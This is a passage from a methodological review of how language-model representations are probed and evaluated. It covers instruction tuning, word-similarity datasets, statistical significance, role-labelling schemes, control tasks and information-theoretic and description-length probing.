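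Li and Subramani also probed checkpoints saved during the training of two decoders. Accuracy for lexemes was highest early in training and tended to decline afterwards, while inflection was already easy to identify at the first checkpoints. Two studies of the same architecture could therefore disagree about lexemes just because one model had trained for longer.

The same measure can behave differently in different model families. Li and Subramani found individual vector entries as large as 8,000 in the middle layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B, while the largest in Llama 3 8B stayed around 30 to 40. Very large entries can dominate cosine similarity, as they did in Timkey and van Schijndel's experiments, so plain cosine values from the two models may not be comparable.

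A model's size is easier to isolate because some model families come in several sizes. The Pythia models were all trained on the same text, and their winning rates in Holmes rose with size from about 20% to 60%. Results on semantics improved gradually, while those on morphology and syntax improved sharply above half a billion parameters.

### Matched encoders and decoders

To isolate the effect of architecture, researchers have to train encoders and decoders themselves. Weller, Ricci and colleagues (2025) did this in *Seq vs Seq* at six sizes, from 17 million to 1 billion parameters. The encoder and decoder of each size, called Ettin models, have the same number of layers and were trained on the same data, up to 2 trillion tokens. They differ in the direction of attention and the training task.

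The encoders did better at deciding whether one sentence follows from another. After fine-tuning, the encoder with 150 million parameters scored 89.2 and the decoder with 400 million scored 88.2. Encoders were also better at retrieving documents, while decoders were better on average at text-generation tasks.

Different data therefore don't fully explain the advantage in judging sentences. But Weller and colleagues fine-tuned the models for this task, so the scores reflect both what the models' vectors contained before and how well the models adapt. The design also can't separate the effects of attention direction and training task, since the two always change together.

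Weller and colleagues tried to turn decoders into encoders by training them on masked words for another 50 billion tokens. Retrieval improved, but performance on sentence pairs hardly changed. They mention a study by Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues with the opposite result, in which models that switched from next-word prediction to masked words usually did better than models trained only on masked words. That study used just 100 billion tokens for pretraining. Weller and colleagues suspect that next-word prediction has an early advantage because the model learns from every token instead of only the masked ones. If so, the better training method depends on how long training lasts.

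*From Tokens to Thoughts* (2025) compares models with human concept categories, such as which things count as birds. Encoders matched the human categories better than decoders, even in a comparison limited to the GPT, Pythia, Cerebras and T5 families to make the training data more comparable. T5 is the only one of these families with an encoder, so the result of this limited comparison may reflect something particular to T5.

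### What fine-tuning changes

Early studies of fine-tuning probed BERT, trained it on an application, and then probed it again. Merchant and colleagues (2020) found that fine-tuning mainly changed the top layers and did not erase linguistic information. Mosbach and colleagues (2020) found that probe accuracy rose or fell depending on the model and the tasks. Fine-tuning rarely helped more than a better way of pooling the original model's vectors, so an apparent effect of training can be as small as the effect of how the vectors are extracted.

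Waldis and colleagues extended the comparison to instruction tuning, using 11 tuned models and their base models. The table shows the changes in winning rate for semantics.

| Base model | Change after instruction tuning |
|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7B | Llama-2-Chat −6% |
| T5, 11B | FLAN-T5 −3% |
| Pythia, 12B | Dolly-v2 −9% |
| Llama 2, 13B | Tülu-2 −13%, Orca-2 −6%, Llama-2-Chat 0%, Vicuna 0% |
| UL2, 20B | FLAN-UL2 +6% |
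| Mixtral, 47B | Mixtral-Instruct +1% |
| Llama 2, 70B | Tülu-2 −9%, Llama-2-Chat +3% |

The average change for semantics is −3%, compared with +5% for syntax. Waldis and colleagues conclude that tuned models get better at mimicking language than at understanding it. The evidence for a loss in semantics is weak. Scores fell for six models, rose for three and stayed the same for two. If increases and decreases were equally likely, nine changes would split at least that unevenly about half the time.

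The size of the change is also hard to interpret. If −3% is in percentage points, a tuned model beat about two fewer of the other 58 models in the benchmark than its base model did. That could reflect a large or a tiny drop in probe scores. A drop at the last layer may also mean that the information is easier to find in an earlier layer, not that it has disappeared.

The four versions of the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 are more informative, because they share a base model but still range from −13% to 0%. The effect of instruction tuning evidently depends on the recipe. Waldis and colleagues suggest that the quality of the examples matters more than their number, since Vicuna used about 125,000 high-quality examples and Tülu about 330,000 of lower quality. The two recipes may differ in other ways, so this is only a guess.

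Results for syntax are just as mixed. In *Encoded but Not Decoded* (2026), the accuracy of syntax probes after instruction tuning fell from 0.924 to 0.847 in Qwen3-0.6B and from 0.826 to 0.625 in Llama-3.2-1B, but rose from 0.569 to 0.660 in Gemma-4 E4B. The individual accuracies are all multiples of 1/48, so the test probably had 48 items. With so few items, only the drop in Llama is clearly larger than the sampling error. The scores are averages over three seeds for training the probe, so they don't show how much retraining the language model would change the result.

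*Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (2026) traces the parts of a model that handle subject–verb agreement in different languages. In five pairs of base and tuned models, tuning did not consistently change how similar these parts were across languages.

### When the vectors change but the score doesn't

Wu and colleagues found that instruction tuning changed the attention mechanism and rotated representations in the small networks inside each layer. *Automatic or Controlled?* (2026) cites this as evidence against some researchers' view that tuning is superficial, changing how a model responds but not what it represents.

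Both descriptions could be right, because a rotation can change every vector without changing how accurate a newly trained probe is. Suppose a model gives true statements the vector (1, 0) and false ones (−1, 0). A probe can tell them apart by the sign of the first entry. If tuning rotates every vector by 90 degrees, the vectors become (0, 1) and (0, −1). The old probe fails, because the first entry is now always 0. A newly trained probe can use the second entry and is as accurate as before, and the cosines between statements stay the same. Real changes are probably more complicated than a pure rotation, but researchers can check for them by testing the base model's probe on the tuned model.

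*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) applied this check, among others, to six pairs of base and tuned models. The main task was to judge whether a German text was written by a human or an AI. Probes separated the two kinds of text well. Tuning changed the models' representations of the texts much less than it changed their answers, which became less accurate on average.

A second task, judging whether statements with and without negation are true, is closer to meaning. Probes scored at or near the maximum on every model, base or tuned, but several base models answered poorly until they were tuned. Because the probe scores had little room to rise, small improvements in the vectors could have gone unnoticed. In fact, when Laubrock copied internal states between base and tuned models, the states of the statement itself in the lower half of the network contributed to the improvement in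 answers, strongly in one of the four models examined.

Input format also makes base and tuned models hard to compare. Tuned models take input in a chat template, which marks where the user's message begins and ends. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) reports that the base version of Qwen3-1.7B produced gibberish when given this template. But if the base model is given plain text and the tuned model is given the template, a difference between them could come from either the tuning or the format.

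Giving both models the same plain text avoids this, but *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026) points out that it may disadvantage the tuned models. The study therefore also tested its 21 tuned models with their own templates. Plain text could also hide part of what tuning does. Laubrock cites work by Minder and colleagues suggesting that much of what chat tuning adds is concentrated at the template's tokens, which plain text doesn't contain.

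### Designs that isolate a cause

A base checkpoint and its tuned version share the same pretraining run, so any difference between them must come from the tuning or from how the researchers tested them. Comparing the two doesn't show which part of the tuning was responsible. Laubrock could narrow this down for two models because their developers had released a checkpoint after each stage of tuning. The drop in accuracy on the authorship task occurred during supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example dialogues, and not in the later stages that optimise for preferences.

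Changing one part of the training data is even more precise. Laubrock fine-tuned models on data that were identical except for 2,000 added news texts, correctly labeled as human- or AI-written. The added examples improved the answers on newspaper and textbook passages but reversed them on chat messages. Everything else was the same, so the added examples must have caused these changes, apart from any random variation between training runs.

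Suites such as Ettin allow controlled comparisons of architectures, as these pairs do for tuning, but with only one run per model, the seed remains uncontrolled. The encoders were better at judging sentence pairs across the range of sizes, so a lucky run is an unlikely explanation. Confirming a one-point difference at a single size would require training both models with several seeds. The same applies to instruction tuning. The strongest design would tune several base checkpoints that differ only in their seed, but few teams can afford this for models with billions of parameters.

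Outsiders can't run most of these experiments on closed models, whose developers do not release the parameters. Laubrock could ask GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 whether an AI had written a message, but could not probe their hidden states or exchange those states between checkpoints. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports how strongly Claude Opus 4.1, also a closed model, represents a concept at different layers, but researchers without access to the model's internals can't repeat the measurement or try another extraction method.

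Holmes includes only models with public parameters, but Waldis and colleagues warn that the training data of some of them, including Llama 2 and Mixtral, is unknown. A high score from such a model may partly reflect test sentences that were in its training data.

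## Experiments that change the dataset or the definition of the property

"Clothes" and "closet" have a similarity rating of 8.00 out of 10 in WordSim-353 but only 1.96 in SimLex-999. Researchers use both datasets to test word similarity, and the two agree more closely on other pairs, such as "coast" and "shore", which are rated 9.10 in WordSim-353 and 9.00 in SimLex-999. According to the SimLex web page of Cambridge's Computer Laboratory, which gives both examples, clothes are closely related to closets but not similar to them, because they differ in material and function. A model that places "clothes" and "closet" close together therefore scores better on WordSim-353 and worse on SimLex-999.

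### Similarity and relatedness

The raters for WordSim-353 were told to give a "similarity score", but on a scale from "totally unrelated" to "very closely related". To test how much the instructions matter, Hill and colleagues had 100 new people rate the WordSim pairs under the SimLex instructions. The mean rating fell from 5.91 to 4.07. The new ratings correlated with the old ones at 0.73 in a subset built around similar pairs, and at only 0.38 in a subset built around pairs that are related but not similar.

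The raters changed along with the instructions, so part of the shift could come from having different raters. That seems unlikely to be the main cause, because a change of raters alone would probably not produce so much more disagreement about related pairs than about similar ones. Researchers can check this with VSE's *Measuring semantic similarity by Word INterchangeability*, a collection by Kliegr and Zamazal that includes new crowdsourced ratings of the same pairs under the original instructions.

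Model scores differ just as much. *A critique of word similarity* (Batchkarov, Kober and colleagues, 2016) tested one set of word2vec vectors on several datasets. The vectors scored 0.64 on WordSim-353 and 0.67 on MEN, whose raters judged relatedness, but 0.31 on SimLex-999. The datasets also contain different words, so the raters' instructions can't explain the whole drop. Hill and colleagues took 900 of the 999 pairs in SimLex-999 from a database of word associations, which supplied many related but dissimilar pairs. Every model they tested on the 333 most strongly associated pairs did worse on those than on the full dataset.

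The choice of dataset can also change which model scores highest. When Hill and colleagues trained three models on the same text, word2vec did best on WordSim-353 and SimLex-999, but an older method called latent semantic analysis did best on MEN. A model by Huang and colleagues did well on WordSim-353 and worst of all on SimLex-999. It also did poorly on MEN, which measures relatedness, so its scores don't show that it captures relatedness instead of similarity.

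The right definition depends on the use. Hill and colleagues suggest that similarity matters more for building a thesaurus and relatedness more for sorting texts by topic. Researchers still disagree about what these tests should measure. *Just Rank* (2022) lists their vague definition of similarity among its main objections and proposes a test that uses only highly similar pairs.

### Which differences are within the noise?

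Most of these datasets are small. *Problems With Evaluation of Word Embeddings Using Word Similarity Tasks* (Faruqui, Tsvetkov and colleagues, 2016) lists ten of them, with an average of 781 word pairs. None has a standard division into development and test items, so researchers who adjust a model until its score improves are tuning it on the test items. If they make their own division, their results aren't comparable with anyone else's. Faruqui and colleagues also complain that papers consistently leave out significance tests.

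The human ratings are uncertain too. Batchkarov and colleagues report that 13 WordSim raters gave "tiger" and "cat" scores from 0.5 to 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. Two people who rated all of MEN on a seven-point scale differed by more than two points on about a tenth of the pairs. At least 36 people rated each SimLex pair, and averaging over that many raters removes much of the disagreement, but it doesn't make up for having few pairs.

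To estimate the effect of the list's length, a researcher can compute a confidence interval. The usual method converts the correlation ρ to a value z whose error is roughly normal:

z = ½ ln((1 + ρ) / (1 − ρ)), with a 95% interval of z ± 1.96 / √(n − 3)

ACL's *WordSimilarity-353 Test Collection (State of the art)*, a public list of results, includes scores of 0.726, 0.733 and 0.748. For ρ = 0.733 and n = 353, z is 0.935 and the margin is 0.105. Converting z ± 0.105 back to correlations gives an interval from 0.68 to 0.78, which contains all three scores. The best scores on the list, at 0.81 and higher, are above this interval.

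The formula was designed for Pearson's correlation and slightly understates the margin of error for Spearman's. Batchkarov and colleagues measured the spread directly by drawing 500 random samples from each dataset, with repeats allowed. For WordSim-353 the standard deviation was 0.04, which implies a margin of about ±0.08.

However, an interval for a single score exaggerates the uncertainty of a comparison, because both models benefit if the list happens to contain easy pairs. Rastogi, Van Durme and Arora (2015), in *Multiview LSA*, therefore calculated the smallest difference between two models that could be significant when both use the same pairs. The last column of the table gives this difference, assuming a 5% significance level and two models whose cosines correlate at 0.9.

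| Dataset | Pairs | word2vec score | Standard deviation | Smallest difference that could be significant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miller–Charles | 30 | 0.71 | 0.12 | 0.138 |
| Rubenstein–Goodenough | 65 | 0.72 | 0.06 | 0.092 |
| WordSim-353 | 353 | 0.64 | 0.04 | 0.039 |
| SimLex-999 | 999 | 0.31 | 0.03 | 0.023 |
| MEN | 3,000 | 0.67 | 0.01 | 0.013 |

By this standard, the gap between 0.726 and 0.748 on WordSim-353 is too small to be significant. So is the 2.1-point lead that GloVe gained over word2vec on SimLex-999 when Zhelezniak and colleagues replaced cosines with rank correlations. The thresholds are also lenient, since the one for WordSim-353 rises to 0.087 if the two models' cosines correlate at only 0.5. Differences below the table's thresholds can be significant only if the cosines correlate more strongly than the table assumes.

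Batchkarov and colleagues also proposed testing the datasets by adding more and more random noise to the word vectors and checking whether the scores fell. On the two smallest datasets the scores sometimes rose, which they counted as a failure of the dataset. *A Critique of a Critique of Word Similarity Datasets* (2017) objects that the outcome seems to depend only on the number of word pairs. If that's right, the noise test provides no information that a confidence interval doesn't, but the small datasets are no more reliable.

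A longer list of pairs makes a score more precise but does not change what it measures. MEN has 3,000 pairs, so it gives a fairly precise estimate of how well a model captures relatedness, but it still gives a poor estimate of how well the model captures similarity.

### One text, three sets of role labels

Probing studies also depend on definitions, because linguists must choose a set of labels before anyone can train a probe. In "Mary bought a book", the annotation scheme PropBank labels Mary as Arg0, a numbered role that covers most agents. VerbNet uses about 30 named roles and labels her Agent. FrameNet defines separate roles for each type of situation, so here she is the Buyer.

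In *A Matter of Framing*, Kuznetsov and Gurevych used English and German texts that carry all three kinds of label. Within each language, they changed only the labels and kept the same sentences, model (multilingual BERT) and probe. The probe learned one set of layer weights for the verb and another for the participant. They summarised each set by its centre of gravity, which is the average layer number weighted by how heavily the probe relied on each layer.

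| Scheme | Role labels (English) | Verb, English | Participant, English | Verb, German | Participant, German |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PropBank | 5 | 5.47 | 6.11 | 5.18 | 6.12 |
| VerbNet | 23 | 4.28 | 6.05 | 5.24 | 6.06 |
| FrameNet | 189 | 4.36 | 6.16 | 5.13 | 5.75 |

The scheme made almost no difference for English participants, but for English verbs the centre lay more than a layer lower with VerbNet and FrameNet than with PropBank. This is probably because VerbNet and FrameNet define roles by groups of verbs. A probe can't assign the role "Buyer" without identifying a verb of buying, and words are easiest to identify from the lower layers. English PropBank is closer to syntax, and its probe used much the same layers as a probe for grammatical relations.

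German PropBank doesn't follow this pattern, since its verb centre is close to those of the other two schemes. Its labels came from a partly automatic conversion of a FrameNet corpus, and a numbered label such as Arg1 has a consistent meaning only within one type of situation. The name "PropBank" therefore refers to different labelling in English and German, much as the semantic-change benchmark's name refers to different versions. This explanation is plausible but less secure than the English result, because the German corpus has less than a quarter as many labelled participants and the probes were much less accurate on it. *The Role of Linguistics in Probing Task Design* (Kuznetsov, 2021) added experiments on dataset size and domain, and still concluded that the scheme can affect probing results.

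The scheme also affects the probe's accuracy and how much pretraining improves it. In English, the probe reached 96% accuracy with PropBank, 94% with VerbNet and 92% with FrameNet. With an untrained copy of the model, it reached 67%, 47% and 18%. PropBank has the highest accuracy but the smallest gain from pretraining, 29 points compared with 74 for FrameNet. Its gain could not have exceeded 33 points because the probe already reached 67% with the untrained model.

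A fourth scheme replaces role names with graded properties, such as whether the participant is sentient or acts on purpose. Kuznetsov and Gurevych trained a separate probe for each of 11 properties and measured R², the share of the variation in human ratings that the probe explained. R² was 0.83 for whether the participant was sentient but only 0.11 for whether it was destroyed, a difference that a single score for "semantic roles" would hide.

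### Is it syntax or semantics?

Researchers also classify the same phenomena differently. Negative polarity items are words such as "ever" and "any" that are normal in "nobody has ever left" but not in "somebody has ever left". BLiMP classifies them as semantics. Graichen and colleagues include them in a review of syntax, in one category with negation, and describe them as lying at the interface between syntax and semantics.

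Studies also classify tense differently. Conneau and colleagues, in a widely used set of sentence probes, count the tense of the main clause as semantic information. Li and Subramani treated past tense as inflection, and their linear probes recovered inflection almost perfectly. A paper that counts tense as semantics may therefore report a high semantic score that comes largely from word endings like "-ed".

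Suppose a model scores 90, 88 and 86 on three syntactic tests, 74 on quantifiers and 70 on negative polarity items. If polarity items count as semantics, the model averages 88 on syntax and 72 on semantics. Moving them to syntax changes the averages to 83.5 and 74, so the gap shrinks from 16 points to 9.5 although the model is the same. These invented numbers roughly match the BLiMP results that Graichen and colleagues collected, in which every agreement category had a median above 85%, while polarity items and quantifiers were both below 75%.

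Comparisons between whole fields are the most vulnerable to this problem. For instance, Waldis and colleagues found that instruction tuning helps syntax and slightly harms semantics, but this result depends on which tasks they placed in each group. Reporting results for each phenomenon lets readers group the results differently.

### Answers that a probe can memorise

Suppose a probe's training data contain "Google" many times, always with the label "organisation", and "Google" also appears in the test data. The probe can label the test item correctly by memorising which label went with that vector. This works even if the vector contains no information about meaning, as long as it is recognisably the same each time. Even a model with random parameters produces such vectors to some extent, because it starts from a fixed vector for each token.

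In *Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets*, Ray Choudhury and Kalra (2023) examined 17 datasets for ten tasks and counted the test items whose word or words also occurred in the training data with only one label. They then removed these items and compared pretrained BERT and RoBERTa with randomly initialised copies.

The table gives accuracies for BERT with a linear probe. The figures for all items are calculated from the reported accuracy after filtering and percentage drop.

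| Task | Items open to memorising | All items: pretrained / random | After filtering: pretrained / random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (OntoNotes) | 98% | 96.5 / 62.1 | 81.6 / 17.4 |
| Names of people, places etc. (OntoNotes) | 71% | 92.9 / 50.7 | 88.0 / 35.8 |
| Semantic roles (OntoNotes) | 32% | 73.3 / 51.0 | 67.8 / 44.5 |
| Difficult pronouns (DPR) | 29% | 50.6 / 50.2 | 48.4 / 49.7 |
| Relations between nouns (SemEval) | 3% | 56.2 / 22.6 | 55.1 / 22.4 |

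Memorising matters most when the word alone nearly determines the label. For parts of speech, filtering widens the gap between the pretrained and the random model from 34 points to 64. For semantic roles, the gap grows only from 22 to 23, because the label depends on two stretches of text and the same combination recurs less often. Filtering reduced the random models' accuracy more than the pretrained models' in 11 of the 17 datasets.

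Ray Choudhury and Kalra conclude that biased test data largely explain why random models sometimes seem as good as pretrained ones. The evidence is strong for tagging words and names, but it doesn't extend to the difficult pronouns, where the linear probe stayed near chance with either model.

Filtering also makes a test harder because the remaining items contain more rare and ambiguous words, so memorising may not explain all of a pretrained model's 15-point drop on parts of speech. The comparison with the random copy is more informative, since both are tested on the same items. Researchers who build a new dataset can avoid the problem by keeping the training and test words separate from the start.

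### The same sentences in other words

A test can also favour models that rely on its particular wording. In *PTEB*, Frank and Afli (2025) examined this for models that turn sentences into vectors. They used a language model, Gemma 3 27B, to paraphrase test items from the MTEB collection, then scored each vector model on the paraphrases using the original human labels. They repeated this six times with different paraphrases. The full study covers 20 datasets and 25 languages.

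These are the average Spearman correlations, multiplied by 100, on nine English sentence similarity datasets:

| Model | Original | Paraphrased | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Embedding 8B | 84.90 | 79.87 | −5.03 |
| mxbai-embed-large | 84.43 | 79.34 | −5.09 |
| E5-Mistral 7B | 81.45 | 78.75 | −2.70 |
| all-mpnet-base | 80.35 | 75.39 | −4.96 |
| EmbeddingGemma 300M | 69.31 | 67.62 | −1.69 |

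Every score falls, but the models' ranking stays the same, including on the average over seven kinds of English task and on the multilingual average. The gaps between the models' scores are less stable. For example, Qwen3's lead over E5-Mistral shrinks from 3.5 points to 1.1.

Paraphrasing changes which model scores highest on five of the nine individual datasets. On STS12, Qwen3 leads with 81.4 on the original sentences but falls to 67.2 after paraphrasing, behind both E5-Mistral and mxbai. Some of the new leads are very small. E5-Mistral beats mxbai on STS12 by 0.3 points, about as much as a single model's score varies between sets of paraphrases.

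Frank and Afli suspect that the models rely on shortcuts in the wording and may be overfitted to MTEB. The paraphrases may also have changed the meaning slightly, so that the original human ratings no longer fit. Gemma rated its own English paraphrases 4.26 out of 5 for similarity to the originals, and three other language models rated them between 4.22 and 4.68. No human checked the English paraphrases. In other languages, the average human rating was 4.05, and 13% of the Hausa paraphrases received a zero.

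Slightly wrong ratings would lower every model's score, so the general drop is weak evidence of shortcuts. The differences between models are stronger evidence, because all five received paraphrases from the same source. E5-Mistral's score fell about half as much as all-mpnet-base's, although the two started from similar scores. A different paraphraser might give other results. In a smaller comparison of language models as paraphrasers, on one dataset, those that changed more of the words tended to cause larger drops.

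### When does variety help?

One could argue that this variety is a strength. Graichen and colleagues, for example, find it reassuring that the field has used several kinds of method, since each has its own weaknesses. The conclusion probably doesn't depend on the flaws of any one dataset if many imperfect datasets support it.

The reply is right if the datasets' flaws are independent. Suppose a claim is false, but each of four datasets has a 30% chance of supporting it because of some flaw. The chance that all four support the claim is 0.3⁴, or less than 1%, if the flaws are unrelated, but 30% if the datasets all share the same flaw.

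Probing datasets often share flaws. Of the 17 that Ray Choudhury and Kalra examined, 14 come from three collections of English text: OntoNotes, the Penn Treebank and the English Web Treebank. Agreement among results on these datasets is weak evidence about other languages, and repeated words could inflate many of the results in the same way.

The datasets also need to test the same claim. High scores on both WordSim-353 and SimLex-999 support the broad claim that a model's vectors contain information about word meaning, but only SimLex-999 tests the narrower claim that the vectors separate similarity from relatedness.

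Probes recover semantic roles better from pretrained models than from random ones under PropBank, VerbNet and FrameNet, in English and German, and also in OntoNotes without the items that a probe could memorise. These tests differ in their labels, texts, models and probes, so a shared flaw is unlikely to explain the result. The claim that role information sits at one particular depth is much weaker, since changing only the labels moved the centre for English verbs by more than a layer.

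## What a trained probe's score means

A probe that tags 97% of words correctly may succeed because the model's vectors already separate nouns from verbs, or because the probe learned the difference from its training labels. Hewitt and Liang (2019) point out in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that a large enough probe with enough labelled examples can learn any task, as long as the vectors preserve everything in the original sentence. Two probes' accuracies are therefore hard to compare unless the probes contributed about equally to them, which the accuracies alone don't show.

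### Control tasks and selectivity

Ray Choudhury and Kalra dealt with memorisation by removing the test items that a probe could have memorised. Hewitt and Liang instead measured how well a probe memorises. Their control task for part-of-speech tagging gives every word in the vocabulary a randomly drawn tag and uses it for each occurrence of that word. If "bank" draws "adverb", it counts as an adverb in every sentence. The random tags are about as frequent as the real ones, but the only way to learn them is to recognise each word and remember its tag. Selectivity is the difference between the two scores:

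selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

The experiments used ELMo, a language model from before transformers became standard. It has two contextual layers on top of a layer of context-free word vectors. The table gives accuracies for part-of-speech tagging with 45 tags. The control accuracies in the last two rows are calculated from the reported selectivity.

| Probe | Vectors | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
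|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | layer 1 | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Network with 1,000 hidden units | layer 1 | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Network with 10 hidden units | layer 1 | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
| Linear | layer 2 | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |
| Linear | untrained contextual layer | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |

On layer 1, the large network beats the linear probe by 0.1 points on the real tags and by 21.6 points on the random ones. Its selectivity is therefore 97.3 − 92.8 = 4.5, compared with 97.2 − 71.2 = 26.0 for the linear probe. The extra 0.1 points could easily come from the network's greater capacity to memorise. Most of that capacity was unnecessary, since a network with 10 hidden units did almost as well on the real tags. Dropout, the most popular way to restrain a probe at the time, did not reliably raise selectivity.

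Two layers can also rank differently by selectivity than by accuracy. With the linear probe, layer 1 leads layer 2 by 0.6 points in accuracy, but layer 2 leads by 5.4 points in selectivity. Hewitt and Liang suggest that words are easier to identify from layer 1, so the probe can rely more on word identity there. They leave open which layer represents parts of speech better.

Low selectivity doesn't show that information is missing. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) reports negative selectivity throughout the training of two models for two syntactic properties (a word's distance from the word it depends on and its depth in the sentence's structure). Both properties depend mostly on context, while the control labels depend only on the word, which is easy to recover from the vectors. The real task is therefore harder than the control task.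 Selectivity for both properties still rose steadily during training, so it was useful for tracking one property over time, but it would be misleading for comparing these properties with parts of speech.

Researchers also use "selectivity" for different quantities. *Cosine Misleads* (2026), a study of models that process images and text, gives each question its own random answer. Memorising those answers can't help with new questions, so the control score should stay near chance. The difference between the real and control scores then mostly measures accuracy above chance. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) similarly shuffles labels example by example, and its control probe scores 48.75%. With Hewitt and Liang's word-by-word labels, the control score can exceed 90%.

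*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) calculates two selectivities for each probe, each with a different control. One control gives every position in a chain of reasoning a fixed random label to test whether the probe relies on position. The other shuffles the real labels within each position to test whether the probe can separate successes from failures at the same point. Both controls are sensible for that study, but the two selectivities measure different things. Belinkov notes that Hewitt and Liang's design suits properties of words and is harder to apply to whole sentences.

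### The information-theoretic objection

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, reject the distinction between a representation that contains information and a probe that learns the task. They start from entropy, H(T), which is the uncertainty about a label T in bits. The mutual information between the label and a vector R is the amount by which the vector reduces that uncertainty:

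I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

Nobody can compute H(T | R) exactly, but a probe's average loss in bits gives an upper bound. The loss equals H(T | R) plus the KL divergence, which measures how far the probe's predicted probabilities are from the true ones and is never negative. Subtracting the loss from H(T) therefore never overestimates, on average, the information R carries about T, and a better probe gives a closer estimate. Researchers who want to measure this information should use the best probe they can train, however complex it is.

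The more striking conclusion concerns what an ideal probe would find. It needs three premises:

1. The quantity that probing should measure is the mutual information between label and representation.
2. Processing a sentence can't add information about its labels. For any function f of a sentence S, I(T; S) ≥ I(T; f(S)). This is a theorem called the data-processing inequality.
3. The model never gives two different sentences exactly the same vectors, so in principle someone could recover the sentence from them.

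Recovering the sentence is a way of processing the vectors, so by the second premise, the recovered sentence can't contain more information about the labels than the vectors do. This gives I(T; f(S)) ≥ I(T; S). The two inequalities together give I(T; f(S)) = I(T; S), so BERT's vectors contain exactly as much information about the labels as the sentence does.

The proof doesn't depend on BERT's training, so it would also apply to an untrained network, provided that different sentences still produced different vectors. With ideal probes, a good model, a bad model and the raw text would all get the same score, which would show only how well the sentence determines the label. The total amount of information therefore can't be used to rank models.

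Real probes may score models differently even when the models contain the same information. A probe has a limited size and learns from a limited number of examples, so its score also depends on how the information is arranged. Similarly, an encrypted letter contains the same information as the original, but most people can read only the original.

The experiments in the same paper illustrate this. Pimentel and colleagues compared multilingual BERT with a control function, which replaces each contextual vector with a fixed vector for the word, such as its fastText vector. The gain is the information in the BERT vectors minus the information in the fixed ones. In theory it can't be negative, because BERT's vector also identifies the word. For part-of-speech labels, however, the estimated gain ranged from −4.2% of the label entropy in Turkish to 8.8% in Korean, and was positive in only five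 of eleven languages. The negative values must be estimation errors, which occur when the probe on BERT's vectors is further from ideal than the probe on fastText's. For grammatical relations, the gain was positive in every language but never above 12.2%.

The second premise is a theorem and the third is very plausible, so anyone who wants to keep probing has to reject the first and say that probing is really meant to measure how easy the information is to extract. Pimentel and colleagues accept this as a meaningful goal and recommend that researchers define it more rigorously. I find this reply convincing, but it affects how studies can be compared.

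How easily a probe can extract information from a model depends on the type of probe and the amount of training data, so a score means little unless the study reports both.

### How different are the two kinds of control?

Pimentel and colleagues also criticise control tasks. In a control task every word has a single label, so "love" gets the same label whether it is used as a noun or a verb. The best solution is a lookup table that returns the label a word had in training and guesses the most common label for new words. Choosing probes for high selectivity therefore means choosing probes that memorise badly, even though remembering facts about words is part of knowing a language.

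This shows that memorising isn't a fault in itself. It is a weaker objection to using control tasks for diagnosis, because a task that can be solved only by memorising is a reasonable way to measure memorisation.

A more serious problem is that the control score depends on the vectors as well as the probe, so selectivity doesn't isolate the probe's contribution. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that control accuracy dropped substantially when the probed model was random. In Hewitt and Liang's results, however, the same linear probe memorised random tags better from the untrained layer (75.7%) than from either trained layer. That untrained layer received ELMo's trained word vectors, which may explain the opposite result.

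Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, argue that control tasks and control functions are nearly equivalent. If researchers measure both in cross-entropy instead of accuracy, each estimate has an error of the form

error = KL(real condition) − KL(control condition) + constant

Each KL term measures how far the probe is from the ideal in that condition. Both methods work well when this distance is about the same in the real and control conditions.

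The derivation assumes that the control labels are independent of the vectors. This is doubtful for Hewitt and Liang's design, which gives every word a fixed random tag, so a vector that identifies the word also determines its tag. The experimental support is weak too. Across more than 10,000 probe settings, the Spearman correlation between the two criteria was 0.16 in English, 0.09 in French and 0.14 in Spanish. Zhu and Rudzicz call this high agreement because accuracy and cross-entropy versions of the same criterion correlate no better, at 0.06 to 0.18. But with correlations this low, the two criteria could often favour different probes, so their scores aren't interchangeable even though their errors have a similar form.

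### Description length

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure how easily labels can be extracted from vectors. Suppose Alice and Bob both have a set of vectors, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. A probe can shorten the message, because a label to which it assigns probability p takes −log₂ p bits to send, which is 1 bit at a probability of 50% and 0.15 bits at 90%. Bob doesn't have the trained probe, so the message length must also include the extra bits he needs to learn it.

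In the online version of the code, Alice sends a small first block of labels without a probe. She and Bob then train identical probes on that block, and she uses the probe to encode the next one. They retrain on all the labels sent so far before each new block. The total length is

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(labels in block i + 1 | their vectors)

where t₁ is the number of labels in the first block, K is the number of possible labels, and pᵢ is the probe trained on the first i blocks. Voita and Titov used eleven blocks. The first contained 0.1% of the data, and each later block roughly doubled the total sent.

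The invented example below has 80 words and four possible labels, so a label costs 2 bits without a probe.

| Block | Labels | Bits per label, model A | Total, A | Bits per label, model B | Total, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 2 | 20 | 2 | 20 |
| 2 | 10 | 1 | 10 | 2 | 20 |
| 3 | 20 | 0.5 | 10 | 1 | 20 |
| 4 | 40 | 0.25 | 10 | 0.25 | 10 |
| All | 80 | | 50 | | 70 |

By the last block the two probes are equally good, so a test of the final probes could show a tie. Model A still has the shorter code because its probe needed fewer examples to become good.

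In Voita and Titov's experiments with ELMo, a large probe on the context-free word vectors tagged 93.7% of words correctly with the real tags and 96.3% with the random ones, so the random tags looked easier by accuracy. Their description length, the number of bits needed to send them, was greater, at 302 kilobits compared with 173 for the real tags. Accuracy put the two tasks in the wrong order in eight of ten probe settings on this layer, and description length in none. A second kind of code, which directly counts the bits needed to send the probe's parameters, gave similar results.

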